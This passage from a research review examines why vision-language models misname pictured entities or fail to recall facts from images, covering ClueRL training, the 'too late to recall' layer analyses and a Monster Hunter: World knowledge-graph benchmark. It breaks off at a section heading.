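The weight λ is 0.7 for the smaller model. Suppose responses average 1,000 tokens, two of the eight are right, and four mention a clue. A wrong response then has an answer score of about −0.6. If it states a clue in 20 tokens, its clue score is +1 and the bonus is 0.7 × 50 × 1 = 35. Training discourages most of that response but strongly encourages the 20 tokens about the clue. This targeting seems to matter, since adding the clue reward to the answer reward did no better than ordinary GRPO.

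The table gives average accuracy over three naming tests and three tests of facts about pictured entities.

| Model | Test | Before training | GRPO | ClueRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Naming | 32.6% | 33.8% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Facts | 43.7% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Naming | 35.6% | 36.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Facts | 50.3% | 51.0% | 51.9% |

ClueRL improved naming by about two points, but GRPO alone, which rewards only right answers, achieved more than half of that gain. The clue bonus added 0.7 and 0.9 points for the two models. This effect is small but may well be real, since ClueRL beat GRPO on all three naming tests for both models. Encouragingly, the fact scores also rose, even though the training included only naming questions.

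The gap between 13.3 points and two partly reflects what each experiment measured. The first used pictures the model could sometimes name and gave it the clue, while the second used every picture and left the model to find a clue itself. Training also changed the models' behaviour only modestly. On WorldVQA pictures for which the team had found a clue, Qwen3.5-4B mentioned it 59.0% of the time before training and 63.2% after.

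Even so, clues don't explain all the improvement. Only 30.4% of the WorldVQA questions had a known clue. Qwen3.5-4B gained 2.3 points on those and 1.0 on the rest, so about half of its total gain came from pictures without one. Min and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to inspect pictures more closely in general. It may also have become more consistent. Of 2,264 pictures from ViQuAE and SimpleVQA, Qwen3.5-9B named 794 correctly in all eight attempts, up from 693.

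The more important problem is that finding the clue often isn't enough. Before training, Qwen3.5-4B mentioned the clue on 59.0% of its attempts at pictures that had one, but gave the right name on only 25.9%. At least 56% of the attempts that mentioned the clue therefore ended without the right name, even if every correct answer mentioned it. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figure is at least 51%. Most likely, these small models don't know what the clue points to. GPT-6 Luna could name the entity from each clue, but it presumably knows much more.

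### Choosing a name from a list

Some evidence suggests that models know more names than they produce. In *Ground Then Rank*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models name entities from Encyclopedic-VQA, first freely and then with a list of candidates from an image search. With the list, accuracy rose from 23.4% to 58.0% for GPT-5.2 and from 25.5% to 40.2% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Ma and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

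The list adds information of its own, though. The search ranked the right entity first for 13.4% of all questions and in its top 20 for 48.8%. So when the right name was in the top 20, taking the first result would have been correct about 27% of the time. GPT-5.2 did far better, so it must have contributed something beyond the search ranking. But a model can choose well by elimination. If it can tell that a flower belongs to the daisy family, it can rule out plants from other families without knowing what the right species looks like.

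### A smaller effect on SimpleVQA

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleVQA*, separated naming from recalling facts in a different way. Their benchmark has 2,025 questions in Chinese and English, each paired with a simpler "atomic" question about what the picture shows. For a question about the year a person was born, the atomic question is who the person is. They took 569 questions that differ from their atomic questions and tested three models on both versions, then asked the original question again with the answer to the atomic question as a hint.

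| Model | Original question | Atomic question | Original with hint | Net reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 56.9% | 61.7% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 51.7% | 59.6% | 64.2% | 26% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 55.4% | 55.7% | 70.0% | 33% |

These reductions are far below 65%. The measures differ slightly because the ViQuAE figure counts only the errors that the name fixed, while the SimpleVQA figures also subtract right answers that turned wrong. But this difference is unlikely to account for most of the gap, since 30% to 38% of the answers were still wrong with the hint.

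The models are older and don't reason at length, which could be part of the reason. But o1-preview, a reasoning model given the hint without the picture, scored only 62.7%. SimpleVQA also includes questions on science, counting and reading text, where knowing what the picture shows may not help much. SimpleVQA dropped or revised any question that four leading models all answered correctly, while ViQuAE had no such filter.

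Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model, shows a similar contrast between the two benchmarks. In Min and colleagues' tests, it named things about equally well on both (41.6% on ViQuAE and 44.6% on SimpleVQA), but answered 55.9% of the fact questions correctly on ViQuAE and only 43.8% on SimpleVQA. So even for the same model, how much of the difficulty comes from naming depends heavily on which facts the test asks for.

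The results of Vo and colleagues on PopVQA are further from Min and colleagues' conclusion. In about 37% of cases, their models confirmed the entity but got the fact wrong even when the question named it. They failed to recognise the entity in only 9% to 23% of cases. The lenient yes/no check makes the 9% to 23% too low, but it can't explain the 37%, because the question gave the models the name. The 37% may be explained by the models being mostly older, and by Vo and colleagues removing every question that any of the models could answer from a blank picture. ViQuAE kept such questions unless an annotator noticed them.

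### What changes when the subject is unfamiliar

Min and colleagues conclude that most errors involve a wrong name and that the right name would fix most of those errors. For an unfamiliar subject, the first claim is probably still true, and wrong names may account for an even larger share of errors, but the second claim may not hold.

ViQuAE is close to a best case for the second claim. Wikipedia covers every entity in it, the answer is always on the entity's page, and each fact was considered well known enough for a quiz. A model that misnames Macmillan was still trained on a lot of text about him. But a creature from a single video game may have only a few fan pages, and a product released last month may not appear in the training data at all. In those cases the model has little to recall even when it is given the name.

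Suppose a model misidentifies the monster in 90% of its errors on some obscure game, but knows the relevant fact for only a fifth of the monsters it misidentifies. Sorting the errors the same way would make naming look like an even bigger bottleneck than on ViQuAE, yet supplying the correct names would remove only 18% of the errors (0.90 × 0.20).

The plant and animal questions from Vo and colleagues suggest that this happens. They include the habitat of the West Indian fuzzy chiton (rocks very high in the intertidal zone) and the home of the temple tree frog (Taiwan). The models still got the fact wrong when given the name in more than half of cases there, compared with about 37% on PopVQA. Species differ from celebrities and logos in more ways than rarity, so the comparison is only suggestive.

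Clues should help less with unfamiliar subjects too. A pair of keys identifies Saint Peter only to someone who has learned that painters gave him keys. A model that has never read about a monster could describe its horns accurately and still be unable to name it. The model would need an outside source to link the horns to a name, and then the name to the facts.

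## Facts a model recalls from a name but not from a picture

Most errors on ViQuAE began with a wrong name. But a model can also name the thing in a picture correctly and still get a fact about it wrong, even though it answers correctly when the question contains the name. Anyone who tested the model only with pictures would conclude that it had never learned the fact.

### Fourteen models against their own language models

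Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested fourteen multimodal models for this problem in *Too Late to Recall*. They took pictures from a collection of Wikipedia images and had GPT-4.1 write a question about each pictured entity, such as who invented it, without naming the entity. This produced a pool of 15,000 questions.

The team first asked each model to name what a picture showed, and discarded the question if the name was wrong. If the name was right, the model answered the question from the picture, and the text-only language model it was built from answered the same question with the name written out. This continued until each pair of models had answered 1,000 questions. Five of the models learned from images from the start and have no separate language model. For those five, the same model presumably answered from the name as well.

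| Model | From the name | From the picture |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% |

Eleven of the fourteen models scored lower with a picture than with a name. The two Gemma 3 models scored the same both ways, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored higher with pictures. With 1,000 questions, a gap of two or three points could be chance, so one or two of the eleven may have no real loss. The drops for the LLaVA models and Pixtral-Large are much too big to be chance.

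Scores for different models aren't comparable, because each model answered questions only about things it had named. LLaVA-MORE-8B and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B are both built on Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 41% on the first model's questions but 36% on the second's. The subjects were also fairly well known. A picture entered the pool only if GPT-4.1 could name its subject, and Pixtral-12B failed on only about 24% of them, while even the best model in the original WorldVQA study failed on more than half of that benchmark.

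Image training often changes the language model's weights, so a multimodal model might do worse because it has forgotten some facts, not because it can't recall them from a picture. To tell these apart, one has to ask the same multimodal model each question twice, once with the name and once with the picture.

### The same model with and without the name

*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) compared how well seven models from the LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4o families recall facts from a name and from a picture. In one version, the question named its subject and came with an uninformative picture, such as random pixels. In the other, the question referred to its subject only through a picture, which showed a landmark, a dish, an everyday object or a handwritten digit.

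A question was kept only if the model could name the thing pictured and could answer correctly when given both the name and the picture. Questions that the model could guess without a useful picture were dropped. On the remaining questions, the models got 84.70% right from the name and 42.05% from the picture.

The gap was widest for digits, where the question was a simple sum such as "the digit in the image + 17". The models got 98.66% right when the question gave the digit and 31.28% when they had to read it from the picture. Adding two small numbers requires no obscure knowledge, so the problem may affect any second step that starts from a picture, not just recalling facts.

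A loss of half is probably an overestimate for ordinary questions. Keeping only questions the model answers correctly when given the name almost guarantees a high score from names, and dropping guessable questions lowers the score from pictures. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) selected less strictly, requiring only that the model name the entity unaided. On its dataset, PopVQA, LLaVA-1.5-7B got 45.3% right from names and 27.6% from pictures, while Qwen2-VL got 47.6% and 43.3%.

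Forgetting can't explain these gaps, because each comparison is within one model. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 18 points here, more than the 11 it lost in Venhoff and colleagues' test. The two tests used different questions, but failure to access stored knowledge could easily account for all 11 points.

### Why the picture may come too late

Venhoff and colleagues' explanation depends on the order in which a language model processes its input. The input passes through a series of layers, each with two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token on its own.

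Take the question of which country the Perito Moreno Glacier is in. Earlier research on text models suggests that recall works roughly like this:

1. In the early layers, the MLPs work on the tokens of the name and add facts associated with it, including Argentina.
2. In the middle and later layers, attention carries the relevant fact to the last token of the input, where the model produces its answer.

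A photograph of the glacier doesn't contain its name. In the LLaVA models, the image tokens start out almost unrelated to word embeddings, with an average cosine similarity between 0.06 and 0.08 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). The layers gradually turn these tokens into a representation that the model can recognise as this glacier, but only around the middle of the stack. By then the information has passed the earlier layers that look up facts, and it can't go back to them. Venhoff and colleagues call this a two-hop problem, because the model has to get from the picture to the entity and then from the entity to the fact.

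Cohen and colleagues noticed a mistake that fits this account. When they asked for the spouse, parent, sibling or child of a pictured person, the models often named the pictured person instead. The models seem to have identified the person but had too few layers left to recall the relative.

### Evidence from inside the models

Venhoff and colleagues tested the explanation on three LLaVA models with large losses and two models that lost little or nothing, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

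They began with attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of a model contributes to an answer. They took 100 questions that a model had answered correctly and ran each one twice, once normally and once with random noise added to the embeddings of the name or picture. Then they estimated how much the prediction would change if they put back a layer's normal output at one token:

score = | Σ *g* × (*h* normal − *h* noisy) |

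Here *h* is one of the numbers in that output, and the sum runs over all of them. The gradient *g* says how quickly the difference between the normal and noisy predictions changes as *h* changes. (The difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.) Suppose the output has only two numbers, with gradients of −2 and 1, and the noise lowered them by 0.3 and 0.1. The sum is

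−2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = −0.5.

Restoring the output would therefore shrink the difference by about 0.5, and the score is 0.5.

In the text-only language models, scores were high in the early layers at the tokens of the name and in the middle-to-late layers at the last token. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the same two places when they worked from a picture, but the LLaVA models used only the middle-to-late layers at the last token. Since the test included only correct answers, the LLaVA models must sometimes reach a fact without the early lookup.

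Attribution scores are approximations, so the team also intervened directly with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. For each LLaVA model, they chose 100 questions that it got wrong from the picture but its language model got right from the name. They then copied the language model's early MLP outputs for the name into the LLaVA model's run. This recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average, while inserting the same outputs at random positions recovered 16%.

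This is good evidence that the LLaVA models lack something the early layers normally produce from a name. The 35% figure probably overstates the benefit, though. A LLaVA model given a picture has no name tokens to overwrite, so the team chose the position they calculated would push it most towards the language model's answer, which was always right in this test. They also reported the best of several ranges of layers. Even with these advantages, about two thirds of the errors remained. A stricter control would insert outputs for a different entity at the chosen position.

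The third method, probing, used a simple classifier to predict which of 50 ImageNet categories a picture showed from a model's internal numbers. The probes did badly in the early layers of the LLaVA models and improved sharply in the middle-to-late ones, while for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B they did well throughout. Because the categories are kinds of thing rather than named individuals, the probes don't directly show when a model recognises a particular glacier.

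### Is lateness really the cause?

If the only problem is that the picture becomes recognisable too late, back-patching should fix it. This method copies the picture's representation from a later layer into an earlier one and runs the model again. In Venhoff and colleagues' test, it recovered only 13% of the lost accuracy, slightly less than inserting the language model's outputs at random. The test may have been unfair, because for LLaVA-1.5-13B the team copied the representations into layers 13 to 23, which are not very early.

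Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) also had little success with facts in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, even though they searched for the best layers to copy from and to. Across five kinds of task, back-patching closed about 32% of the gap between pictures and text, but on factual recall it added only 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points. One of their three models, Gemma-3-12B, may have had little to gain.

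Cohen and colleagues also tested the timing by freezing the image tokens at an early layer, so that later layers couldn't refine them, and checking which entities a model could still identify. If late identification causes the loss of accuracy from name to picture, the loss should be much smaller for these entities. In one version of LLaVA-MORE-8B, it was 18.2 points for entities identified early and 15.4 for the rest. But the model was also more accurate on the first group when given names. As a share of that accuracy, it kept 59% for the first group and 55% for the second. A version with a different vision encoder kept 56% and 50%. Both differences are in the predicted direction, but small.

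These results are compatible if, as Cohen and colleagues suggest, the identity is sometimes present in the image tokens early on but doesn't reach the words of the question until later. This would also fit the probing results, because Venhoff and colleagues probed the tokens of the question, not those of the image.

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, give more evidence that image tokens are meaningful to the language model even in its early layers. They compared image tokens with the representations of words in full sentences, and found a meaningful match for 68% of them on average across layers and models. Even at the input, the image tokens most resembled what the middle layers produce from text. The early layers may therefore receive pictures in a form that they normally produce for later layers and don't use themselves. But a match such as "clocks" for part of a tower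 doesn't show that the model can identify the tower.

So the LLaVA models seem to bypass the early lookup, but it is less clear whether they recognise the picture late, pass its identity on late, or represent it in the wrong form.

### Naming the thing first

Whatever the cause, a simple remedy may be to have the model name the entity before it answers. Once the model has written "Perito Moreno Glacier", those words become part of its input and go through every layer from the first, just like a name in a question. Venhoff and colleagues repeated their test with a prompt that told the multimodal models to describe the picture, identify the entity and summarise what they knew about it before answering. The language models also reasoned before answering, but they started from the name.

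| Model | From the name, with reasoning | From the picture, with reasoning | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 46% | 28% | 18 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 35% | 18% | 11 | 17 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 45% | 37% | 16 | 8 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 72% | 71% | 12 | 1 |
| Pixtral-12B | 45% | 48% | 5 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35% | 43% | 2 | −8 |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 79% | 4 | 0 |

Reasoning removed nearly all of the gap for the Pixtral models and GPT-4o, and half of it for LLaVA-1.5-13B. It didn't narrow the gap for the two smaller LLaVA models, and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost a point, perhaps because it is bad at following instructions to reason.

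The result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is odd because it had almost no gap to close but gained 15 points, while its language model gained five. Either reasoning about a picture helps in some way other than supplying the name, or there was a real gap that the original comparison didn't show. This second explanation is possible because the developers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on more than four trillion further tokens, from which it may have learned facts that the original language model lacks. Its score from pictures could then match the language model's score from names even if it failed to recall many facts it knew. The same could be true of the 72B version, so a small gap in this comparison is weak evidence that heavy image training fixes the problem. The attribution and probing results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B are better evidence because they don't depend on what the language model knows.

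*Reading, Not Thinking* offers a rival explanation for why models do worse with images. 

*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) reports that when the input is a picture of written text, models write shorter answers and skip reasoning steps, but don't lose access to knowledge. This effect can't explain the basic gap in Venhoff and colleagues' test, where both models had to answer in one to five words without reasoning, but it could add to the gap in ordinary use.

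Prompting a model to reason may also help less than training it to. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words in exam questions with pictures of the same things and tested 42 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6. All of them scored lower with the pictures, by 4.2 to 47.4 points. Models trained to reason lost 10.1 points on average and the others 25.5, but telling a model to think step by step did not reliably reduce the loss. These losses include failures to recognise the pictures. The loss was much smaller when the pictures showed the written words instead.

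Ashok and colleagues point out that relying on names has drawbacks, because writing out a description takes extra tokens and the model may leave out the object that matters when a picture contains many.

### How much apparent ignorance is failed access

Vo and colleagues' results cover somewhat newer models, including Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B. In 14.4% to 21.0% of cases on PopVQA, a model passed the recognition check and got the fact wrong, but got it right once the question contained the name. On plants and animals, the range was 13.0% to 21.3%. Counting the facts that the models missed even with the name, we roughly estimate that the models corrected 28% to 36% of their missed facts on PopVQA when given the name, and 17% to 30% on plants and animals.

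These shares may be too high, because the recognition check was lenient and a model may sometimes have needed the name to identify what was pictured. The shares also include answers that became right when the model was given the name, but they don't subtract answers that became wrong. This may be why Gemma-3-12B has such failures here but no overall gap in the fourteen-model comparison.

A model may recall far fewer facts from a picture than from a name mainly because it can't identify what the picture shows, rather than because it fails to recall facts about something it has recognized. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, GPT-5.2 scored 67.7 on facts about cultural concepts when given the name and 40.2 when given a picture. But it scored only 44.6 on naming the concepts, so failure to identify them could explain the whole difference.

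Failed access probably explains a smaller share of errors on rare subjects, because it can only happen when the model recognises the subject and has learned the fact. Both are less likely for an obscure moth than for a famous building. The lower share for plants and animals weakly supports this.

When a model can't recall a fact from a picture, supplying the name may be enough if it has learned the fact, but a fact it never learned has to be retrieved. Telling these cases apart in advance would be useful. Vo and colleagues trained probes to do this before the model answered, and the best type averaged 53.5 on a scale where chance is 49.8 and a perfect score is 100.

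Predicting whether an answer will be wrong is easier. For one LLaVA model, Ashok and colleagues' probes detected failed access with 93% to 99% accuracy on the kinds of question they were trained on. On OK-VQA, a set of general questions about pictures, the model used a probe trained on the other datasets to decline questions it was likely to get wrong. It answered about 40% of all questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined the rest. When it instead used the probability it assigned to its own words to decide when to decline, it answered 34% correctly and 24% incorrectly.

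## A knowledge graph for the video game Monster Hunter: World

*Taming the Untamed* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a knowledge graph can supply facts that a model never learned, using Monster Hunter: World, an action game in which players fight large monsters. Experienced players built the graph by hand, and it contains the facts needed for every question in the test.

Of the thirteen models, GPT-4o did best at searching the graph with its own vision, answering 51% of questions correctly, up from 31% without the graph. When human-written descriptions replaced all the pictures, the same kind of search reached 74%. So the graph contained the facts, but GPT-4o often failed to identify which of them applied to the pictures.

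### Why a game

Most multimodal knowledge graphs come from web pages or existing image-question datasets. Current models have probably learned much of that material in training, which makes it hard to tell whether a right answer came from the graph or from memory. A game reduces this problem because its imaginary, computer-generated creatures look unlike most of what a vision encoder has processed, and many of its rules hold only inside the game.

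Monster Hunter is a very popular series, so the models already know something about it. With nothing to look up, GPT-4o scored 31%, compared with 3% for a volunteer who had never played. Many rare subjects are much more obscure than Monster Hunter.

### What the players built

Three players, each with more than 200 hours in the game, collected information from wikis and from videos on YouTube and Bilibili. Each player built small graphs for single monsters, and the team merged 22 of these into one. The merged graph has 341 entities, of which 265 are attacks, or about twelve per monster. The rest include the monsters, fight phases, elements and attack effects.

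The relations contain much of the game's logic. The graph has 16 basic relations, including "has attack action of" and "continues with attack action of", and another 142 that add a condition, such as the monster being angry or sticking to a wall. The monster Kushala Daora has one set of attacks on the ground and another in the air, and certain attacks move it between these phases. Brachydios has slime on its fists and head, and when the slime changes colour, both the attack and its effect change.

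The attacks also come with pictures or short video clips, most of them one to five seconds long. Because the tested models could not take video, the players picked up to ten still frames from each clip. They also wrote a description of each clip. The graph's clips all come from the game's arena, while the clips in the questions come from the wild, so a model can't match the two by finding an identical scene.

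### The questions

The 238 questions fall into six kinds. The last column gives the average number of graph entities needed for an answer.

| Kind | Task | Questions | Entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual information | State a fact about a monster, such as its habitat | 24 | 1.0 |
| Attack recognition | Identify an attack that is about to start, under way or just finished | 109 | 2.3 |
| Combo premonition | Predict which attacks come next | 28 | 3.5 |
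| Condition awareness | Notice anger, terrain or a change of phase and anticipate the fight | 29 | 2.4 |
| Proc effect insight | Work out how an attack or the surroundings affect the monster | 35 | 3.0 |
| Cross-monster analysis | Compare the attacks or behaviour of different monsters | 13 | 4.1 |

Attack recognition makes up 46% of the test. It is a naming task like those in WorldVQA, except that the model has to name a movement.

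One of the paper's examples shows what the other kinds involve. A clip shows the monster Rathian performing an attack called Triple Rush, and the question is which attack follows. The graph has the answer two steps away from Rathian:

- Rathian → has attack action → Triple Rush
- Triple Rush → continues with → Bite

By default the question includes the monster's name, so finding Rathian in the graph is easy. The model must then identify the attack from the pictures. Rathian has other attacks with their own follow-ups, and a model that mistakes the Triple Rush for one of those will follow the wrong link in the graph and may return another of Rathian's attacks instead of the correct follow-up.

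### How the search works

The search needs no training. One model does all the work, with a different prompt for each step:

1. **Describe.** The model turns the frames in the question into a written description.
2. **Choose a starting monster.** It picks one from the list of monsters in the graph.
3. **Expand.** It reads the names of the entities connected to the current one, along with the relations and conditions, and selects those that might help. The prompt tells it to include every attack that isn't highly irrelevant.
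4. **Check.** For each entity it has selected, it judges whether the path from the monster to that entity contains enough to answer the question. If not, the search goes back to step 3 and tries to extend the path.
5. **Answer.** When there is nothing left to extend, the program converts the first five paths into text. The model answers from that text and the original frames.

For the Rathian question, the first round would retrieve several of Rathian's attacks but not what follows them, so the search has to continue. The second round can reach Bite through Triple Rush, and the final text would include the facts that Rathian has the attack Triple Rush and that Triple Rush continues with Bite.

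The check only decides whether to extend a path and never deletes one, so any wrong attack added at step 3 stays in the results, and the model has to ignore it when it answers. The search is also slow, taking GPT-4o an average of about seven rounds of calls and 92 seconds per question.

### Six test conditions

Wang and colleagues ran the models under six conditions that differ in two ways. Either the model looks at the pictures itself or it gets the players' descriptions of them, and it has no graph, searches the graph, or receives exactly the right facts from it. These are GPT-4o's results:

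| The question's pictures | Facts from the graph | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Own vision | None | 31.2% |
| Human description | None | 39.2% |
| Own vision | Search, with GPT-4o describing all the graph's clips beforehand | 40.5% |
| Own vision | Search, with GPT-4o describing each clip when it gets there | 51.1% |
| Human description | Search, with human descriptions of the graph's clips | 73.8% |
| Human description | The right facts supplied, with human descriptions | 85.7% |

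The distance from the first row to the last is the most that perfect descriptions and perfect retrieval could add together. The better of the two searches with GPT-4o's own vision closes

(51.05 − 31.22) / (85.65 − 31.22) = 36%

of that distance. Human descriptions throughout close 78%. The last 22% is what GPT-4o still loses by having to find the facts itself, even with good descriptions. And it got about one question in seven wrong with the right facts in its input.

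Other models show much the same pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet closed 25% of its gap with its own vision and 68% with human descriptions. Gemini 1.5 Pro closed 30% and 76%, and the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B closed 23% and 66%.

Human descriptions and graph search help far more together than separately. For GPT-4o, human descriptions without the graph added 8 points, and searching the graph with descriptions GPT-4o had written beforehand added 9. Searching with human descriptions added 43. This makes sense because naming a Rathian's charge takes both an accurate description of the movement and a list of Rathian's attacks to match it against.

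Wang and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that missing knowledge does more harm than poor vision. This is true for a model working alone. Describing the question's pictures to GPT-4o raised its score by 8 points, and also giving it the right facts raised the score by another 46. But once the model has a complete graph to search, poor vision is the larger obstacle.

### What counts as vision here

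The human descriptions probably reflect knowledge of the game as well as what is visible in the clips. Knowledgeable players described both the question clips and the graph clips. They would tend to pick out the same telling details of an attack each time, perhaps in the same words, which makes the two descriptions easier to match.

The slides show two descriptions of the same clip of the monster Zinogre. One, which reads like a model's, goes through six frames in turn and repeatedly mentions the glow of electricity around the body. The other, presumably a player's, describes Zinogre raising its right claw, pressing it to the ground on its left and sweeping it in a wide arc that throws up lightning. The frame-by-frame version mentions a raised forelimb but doesn't describe the movement as a whole. In another pair, the apparently human description explicitly describes Zinogre as being in its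 charged phase. "Charged Phase" is an entity in the graph, so whoever wrote that description had already done part of the recognition.

So a model with better vision but no experience of the game might not reach 74%. The two human volunteers' results give some idea of what it could reach, because they used the graph with their own vision. Each answered the questions first without the graph and then with it.

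| | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced player | 52.5% | 90.3% |
| Person new to the series | 3.4% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 51.1% |

The newcomer started 28 points behind GPT-4o and finished 10 points ahead, so someone who knows almost nothing about the game can get a lot out of the graph by looking at its clips. This supports the view that GPT-4o struggled mainly with the pictures, and the evidence doesn't depend on anyone's descriptions. However, it comes from only one person, who had already seen each question once before using the graph.

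### What the search brought back

Wang and colleagues also compared the paths each search returned with the gold evidence, the paths they had marked as necessary. Recall is the share of the necessary paths that the search found, and precision is the share of the returned paths that were necessary.

| Search | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, clips described beforehand | 26% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, clips described during the search | 28% | 56% |
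| GPT-4o, human descriptions | 51% | 70% |
| Person new to the series | 71% | 65% |
| Experienced player | 92% | 85% |

Using its own vision, GPT-4o missed almost half of the information it needed, and nearly three quarters of what it retrieved was irrelevant. The low precision is partly due to the prompt, which favours including attacks. But precision nearly doubled when the same procedure used human descriptions, so a large part of the problem must come from GPT-4o failing to recognise what the clips show.

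A model can retrieve the right path and still answer wrongly. In one example, GPT-4o was asked what the monster Glavenus does after a Heated Tailspin. It retrieved the correct path along with two others, but described the Heated Tailspin itself. Conversely, on questions that compare monsters, the models often answered correctly after retrieving the wrong paths, which Wang and colleagues attribute to built-in knowledge. These answers count towards accuracy even though the retrieved evidence does not support them.

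To find out which step matters most, the team replaced GPT-4o in one step at a time. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet writing the final answers, accuracy fell from 51.1% to 49.9%, and with the open model InternVL2.5-78B it fell to 48.6%. Both drops are small enough to be due to chance. Using the same two models for the check, where the model looks at the graph's clips, lowered accuracy to 47.2% and 41.3%, respectively.

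In the reverse experiment, InternVL2.5-78B scored 30.8% on its own, 34.1% when GPT-4o did the check and 38.8% when GPT-4o wrote the final answers. A weak model therefore loses a lot in the last step too, perhaps because that step also involves looking at the question's frames and choosing among the paths.

### Describing the clips during the search

GPT-4o scored 10.5 points higher when it described each clip on reaching it, with the question and the path so far in its input, than when the clips were all described in advance. Seven of the thirteen models improved this way, one stayed the same and five got worse. The table shows the three largest gains, the tie and the five losses.

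| Model | Described beforehand | Described during the search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31.6% | 40.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.3% | 43.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 32.1% | 31.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38.4% | 37.1% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 21.9% | 16.9% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 18.1% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.1% | 35.4% |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost about one question and Gemini 2.0 Flash about three, which are differences too small to be meaningful. GPT-4o mini had a meaningful loss. It beat every other model, including GPT-4o, with descriptions written beforehand, but lost about three quarters of its gain from the graph when it described clips along the way.

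MiniCPM-o and DeepSeek-VL2 seem to have had a more basic problem, since their recall dropped to 2% and 0.4%. In this version, the check requires a yes or no and a description in one response, separated by a semicolon. Small models may have failed to follow this format, in which case the search would have failed for reasons unrelated to vision.

Wang and colleagues think the stronger models improved because knowing the question helped them notice the relevant details, but their measurements only weakly support this. GPT-4o judged whether each model's description of a clip was similar to the human one. The share judged similar rose from 28.1% to 29.5% for GPT-4o's own descriptions and from 16.1% to 17.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro's. These increases are very small compared with the accuracy gains of 9 to 11 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's descriptions improved more, from 27.8% to 32.1%.

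A simpler explanation is that the model has the actual frames in its input during the check only if it describes the clips during the search. If it described them beforehand, it has only its own text, which may have left out the one movement that identifies the attack.

Whatever the reason for the gain, fewer than a third of GPT-4o's descriptions resembled the human ones. GPT-4o also judged the similarity, which is somewhat subjective, and the players agreed with its verdicts on descriptions about 84% of the time. Even so, the figure is low enough to be good evidence of a problem with visual perception.

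The team also replaced GPT-4o's advance descriptions of the graph's clips with descriptions by two specialised video models, InternVideo2.5 and VideoChat-Flash. Only 5% to 6% of these resembled the human descriptions, yet GPT-4o still answered 37.0% of the questions correctly with InternVideo2.5's descriptions and 34.5% with VideoChat-Flash's, compared with 40.5% with its own and 31.2% with no graph. So some of the graph's benefit doesn't depend on the clips. The written facts explain part of it. The attack names probably help too, because many, like "Head Slam" and "Tail Swipe", describe what the monster does. Once the model has the list for the right monster, naming an attack is closer to answering a multiple-choice question with a dozen options. Lists of candidate names helped models on Encyclopedic-VQA in a similar way.

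### The help in the questions

Even when the model uses its own vision, the questions contain a good deal of help. They give the monster's name and, where relevant, extra information that the frames don't show clearly, such as that the monster is angry. Wang and colleagues reasonably say that a player would normally know these things. The supplement to *Taming the Untamed* reports what happened when they took them away from GPT-4o:

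| The question includes | Right starting monster | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name and extra information | 100% | 51.1% |
| Name only | 100% | 40.8% |
| Extra information only | 73.7% | 37.8% |
| Neither | 52.1% | 27.3% |

Without the name, GPT-4o picked the wrong starting monster for about a quarter of the questions. If every such search failed and the others went as well as before, accuracy would be

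0.737 × 0.511 = 0.377,

which is almost exactly the observed 37.8%. The same calculation for the last row predicts 21%, which is too low, so a wrong start doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. Some of the right answers may have come from memory.

Without the name or the extra information, searching the graph gave a lower score than the 31.2% GPT-4o got without the graph. The comparison is unfair to the graph because GPT-4o had both kinds of help when it scored 31.2%, and there is no score for GPT-4o without the graph and without that help. But the result shows how much the search relies on a correct starting point. Someone who photographs an unfamiliar moth usually can't supply one, and the errors on ViQuAE showed that models often can't either.

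Using still frames chosen by the players also helped slightly. When the team instead sampled two frames per second automatically, accuracy with descriptions made during the search fell from 51.1% to 48.4%.

### How firm the numbers are

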